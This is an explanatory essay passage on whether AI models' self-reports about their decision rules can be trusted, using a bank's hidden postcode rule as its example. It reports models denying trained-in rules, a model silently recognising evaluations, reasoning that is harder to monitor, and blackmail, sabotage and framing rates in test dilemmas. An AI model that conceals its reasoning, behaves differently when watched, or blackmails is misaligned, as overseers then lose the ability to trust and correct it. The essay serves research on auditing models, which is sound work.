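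Self-reports about decision rules are easier to calibrate because researchers can check them against decisions. The bank could train the postcode rule into some copies of a model, leave it out of others, and count how often each group denies using it. But models seem to describe narrow, trained-in rules much better than tendencies nobody deliberately trained in, so rates measured this way would probably overstate how informative the answers are.

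The wording of the question also affects the ratio. Blandfort and Pawar got more informative answers by asking models which of two situations would produce more of a behaviour, instead of asking for a rate. The answers correlated 0.22 with behaviour across the tests that allowed this question, compared with 0.04 for direct self-reports across all the tests.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The 82% figure assumes that the admission and the test are separate pieces of evidence. Suppose the bank shows the model its test results, and the model replies, "It looks as though I penalise that postcode." The bank might be tempted to multiply by 8 for the test and by 5 for the admission. The correct calculation is

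P(test result and report if rule) = P(test result if rule) × P(report if rule and test result)

with a matching line for a model without the rule. If the model bases its reply only on the table, it will say the same thing whether or not it follows the rule, since the table is the same. The last term is then equal in both lines and cancels out. The chance stays at 47%, and the bank has merely heard its own evidence read back to it.

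If a loan officer corrects her account after seeing an auditor's figures, her new account may be true, but it doesn't confirm the figures. Plunkett and colleagues avoided this problem by never letting a model make choices and report its weights in the same conversation.

Models don't seem to be especially good at interpreting their own records. Blandfort and Pawar found that models predicted their own behaviour no better from their own history than from another model's.

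Repeated questioning can cause the same mistake less obviously. If the bank asked ten times and treated the denials as independent, it would lower the chance from 10% to about 4.5%. But if training taught the model to deny the rule, that training produces the tenth denial as well as the first. Repetition shows how stable an answer is, and averaging removes some random variation, but neither corrects an error that all the answers share.

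The bank's starting estimate and the model's report can also rely on the same information. Models' answers about themselves seem to draw largely on general knowledge of AI assistants. The bank's 10% estimate already included that kind of knowledge because it came from audits of similar models. The model's answer adds evidence only if it reflects something about this particular model.

### From human error to machine error

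People's mistakes about themselves are often given as a reason to distrust what machines say about themselves. The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. People often give false accounts of what caused their choices.
2. These accounts go wrong because people construct them from common beliefs about why anyone would make such a choice.
3. Language models learned how to explain choices from text that people wrote.
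4. A model's account of its own choices therefore also comes from common beliefs, not from its own processing.
5. Its account is therefore poor evidence of its operative rule.

People often give false accounts, but how often depends heavily on what they are explaining. Timothy Wilson, who wrote the 1977 paper with Nisbett, later limited its conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying in 2002 that people have privileged access to the causes of their responses "to the extent that" the conscious self causes them, and that the earlier argument was wrong about such cases. People choosing homes also described how much weight they gave each attribute more accurately than observers who had watched all their choices, so common beliefs don't explain every accurate report.

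The weakest step is from 3 to 4. A child learns the word "headache" from other people and then uses it to report her own headaches. A model could also learn from people how to phrase an explanation but draw the content from its own processing. The models that learned random preferences for Macbeth could not have found those preferences in human writing, yet their reports were roughly right. However, Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its sum using the method taught in school, which is what we would expect if the argument were right.

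Machines may even be less accurate than people when they do rely on common beliefs to describe themselves. Those beliefs developed from long experience of human beings, so a person who applies them to herself will often be right by luck. Haiku was wrong to say that it added by carrying the 1, though a schoolchild who said the same would probably be right.

Investigators can also test models in ways they can't test people. They can give two copies of a model the same application with different addresses, and neither will remember the other version. They can ask about a decision before the model makes it, after, or without having the model make it at all. These tests make errors much easier to find, though they don't make a model more truthful or self-aware.

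Investigators can also examine a model's internal states for things it has not said. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with two copies of a model. One learns to turn activations into a written description, and the other learns to rebuild the activations from that description. If the rebuilding works, the description must contain information about the original state. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so.

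The descriptions are not transcripts of a model's thoughts. The training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward faithful or easily understood descriptions, so the researchers checked their audit findings with other methods. The findings also complicate the bank's test, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

Inspection may matter more as models write down less of their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

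People's mistakes in reporting their own rules are a reasonable ground for doubting the self-reports of a model that nobody has tested. Once researchers have compared a model's reports with its behaviour, their measurements are better evidence than the analogy with people. For broad tendencies, models' reports have matched their behaviour less well than people's reports did in most human studies.

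### Self-reports as commitments

So far we have judged a self-report as we would a thermometer reading, by whether it matches the facts. Some philosophers think this misses what people are usually doing when they speak about their own minds.

The philosopher Richard Moran imagines a woman who has complete and accurate information about her own mind but no influence over anything in it. She knows her beliefs and desires as a telepath might know somebody else's. Jane Heal explains Moran's point with a similar case, in which a person reliably diagnoses herself the way a psychoanalyst would. Such a person could accurately report an attitude without endorsing it. Moran concludes that accurate observation can't be what gives people their ordinary authority about their own minds.

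On his view, much of that authority comes from making up one's mind. Gareth Evans noticed that when someone is asked "Do you think there is going to be a third world war?", she thinks about world affairs, not about her own mind. She answers by deciding what to believe.

McGeer's *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority* (2007) puts more emphasis on other people. If a man says he has forgiven his sister, his family will rely on it and complain if he keeps bringing up the quarrel. He can then apologise, explain himself, take back the claim or start behaving differently. McGeer argues that people learn to make their words and deeds match by adjusting either one. The man's statement can be reliable partly because he makes it true afterwards.

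*Self Knowledge and Resentment* (2021) distinguishes commitments from dispositions, which are a person's urges and tendencies. Someone can have a commitment and often fail to live up to it, so a mismatch between their stated rule and their behaviour doesn't necessarily show that they lack the commitment. Suppose the loan officer says "I look only at income and debt", and the auditor shows that addresses also affected her decisions. She might reply that she still means to decide by income and debt alone. If she started covering the addresses before reading the files, her statement could become good evidence about her decisions over the next two years, even though it was bad evidence about the last two.

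Her self-report would become good evidence only if she followed through, however, and she can't correct an influence she hasn't noticed. *Elusive reasons* (2003) draws on social psychology to make a related objection, that a person can be the author of an attitude and still lack authority about what it is. For example, she may decide to ignore postcodes and still be influenced by them.

McGeer uses the commitment view to explain why people owe one another some deference about their own minds, and ties this deference to treating them as rational, responsible agents. Whether a language model is such an agent is disputable, but the bank can ask the narrower question of whether a model's stated principles affect what it does.

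### Teaching a model its principles

A person's commitment can affect their later behaviour through memory, conscience and other people's expectations. A model's statement in one conversation has no effect on the next unless someone includes it in the prompt, stores it where the model can read it or uses it in training.

Developers train models on statements of principle. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether such training improves behaviour in fictional dilemmas where a model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of conversations and averaged its misbehaviour across the three kinds of dilemma.

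| Additional training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples, with more reasoning about ethics in the replies | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of that material | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas themselves | about 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without a final rewrite to fit Claude's constitution | 19% |

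The constitution is Anthropic's account of how Claude should act and why. The advice conversations were effective with about one twenty-eighth as much text as the larger set of temptations, even though the model in them was only advising someone else. They also produced the best overall result on a broader automated check for misbehaviour.

The examples of resisting temptation all showed good conduct, with or without the extra ethical reasoning, so conduct alone can't explain the difference between 15% and 3%. The extra reasoning is the obvious explanation, but the replies containing it may also have differed in other ways, such as tone or care. The researchers got those replies by instructing the model to value things such as honesty and human oversight, then removed the instructions before training. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

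The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. In the most successful version, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Among their experimental models, those that remembered the constitution better also gave more fitting answers to open questions and did better on the blackmail test. This matters because a model might learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. The researchers took the result as a sign that the models were "somewhat internalizing the content".

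This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence against mere recitation. The models had received different amounts and mixtures of training text, which could have improved recall and conduct separately. The models also answered "What does Claude think?" differently from "What do you think?", and this gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. A good answer about what Claude believes may therefore partly describe a character the model has read about.

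Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, provide more direct evidence that written principles can shape behaviour. They first trained models on documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave, then on examples of good conduct. Two models given identical examples could adopt different values if their documents had discussed different specifications. Like the loan officer's old files, the examples fit more than one rule, and the documents influenced which rule a model applied in new situations.

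Influencing behaviour in some new situations is still far from governing it everywhere. In the December update, Lindsey cautions that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a researcher's general assessment, not a measured rate, but Kutasov and colleagues give an example. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas resembling the blackmail test, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

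The two positions are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found methods that carried over unusually well to the situations they tested, but they say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in other situations. A stated principle can help cause a model's good conduct in one setting and have little effect in another. The bank can't infer from a model's excellent advice about discrimination that the model will ignore postcodes when it processes loans.

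### Three uses of the same statement

Suppose the bank's model outputs the statement, "I consider only income and debt, never the address." The bank could treat this as a hypothesis to test, as a commitment to hold the model to, or as evidence of the rule the model follows.

To serve as a hypothesis, the statement only has to be specific enough that a test could prove it wrong. It predicts that changing an address will never change a decision, so the bank can test it by submitting applications that differ only in the address. The model needn't be honest or know anything about itself, and a guess from another model would work just as well. If the model based its account on past decisions, the bank should test that account on new ones. Self-reports are especially helpful when they include something the auditor hadn't considered, such as spelling mistakes. But the bank shouldn't skip testing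 a feature just because the model didn't mention it, since models often leave out influences on their decisions.

To use the statement as a commitment, the bank needs to decide what would count as a breach, keep checking for breaches and have someone who can correct them. The statement doesn't have to be true at first, but the bank can't rely on the model to make it true, so the bank or the developer has to take responsibility for that. They might retrain the model and test it again, or remove addresses from the applications, though other details could still reveal where people live. A good record under these conditions is evidence that the arrangement works, even if the model's original statement was a guess.

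The bank needs much more to use the statement as evidence of the rule the model actually follows. It needs to know how often similar models give this answer when they follow a hidden rule and when they don't. It needs to be sure that the answer doesn't repeat evidence it has already counted and that it improves on the observer baseline. It also needs a reason to expect the reports to stay accurate after the next update, ideally that they are based on the states that drive the model's decisions.

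The last two uses can interfere with each other. A developer who wants a model to commit itself to ignoring addresses may train it to say that it ignores them. If the training works on every version of the model, those with the postcode rule and those without it will all deny having it. The likelihood ratio for a denial is then 1, and the bank learns nothing by asking. The developer could reduce this problem by keeping some questions about addresses out of the training, then checking whether models that follow the rule still answer them differently from models that don't.
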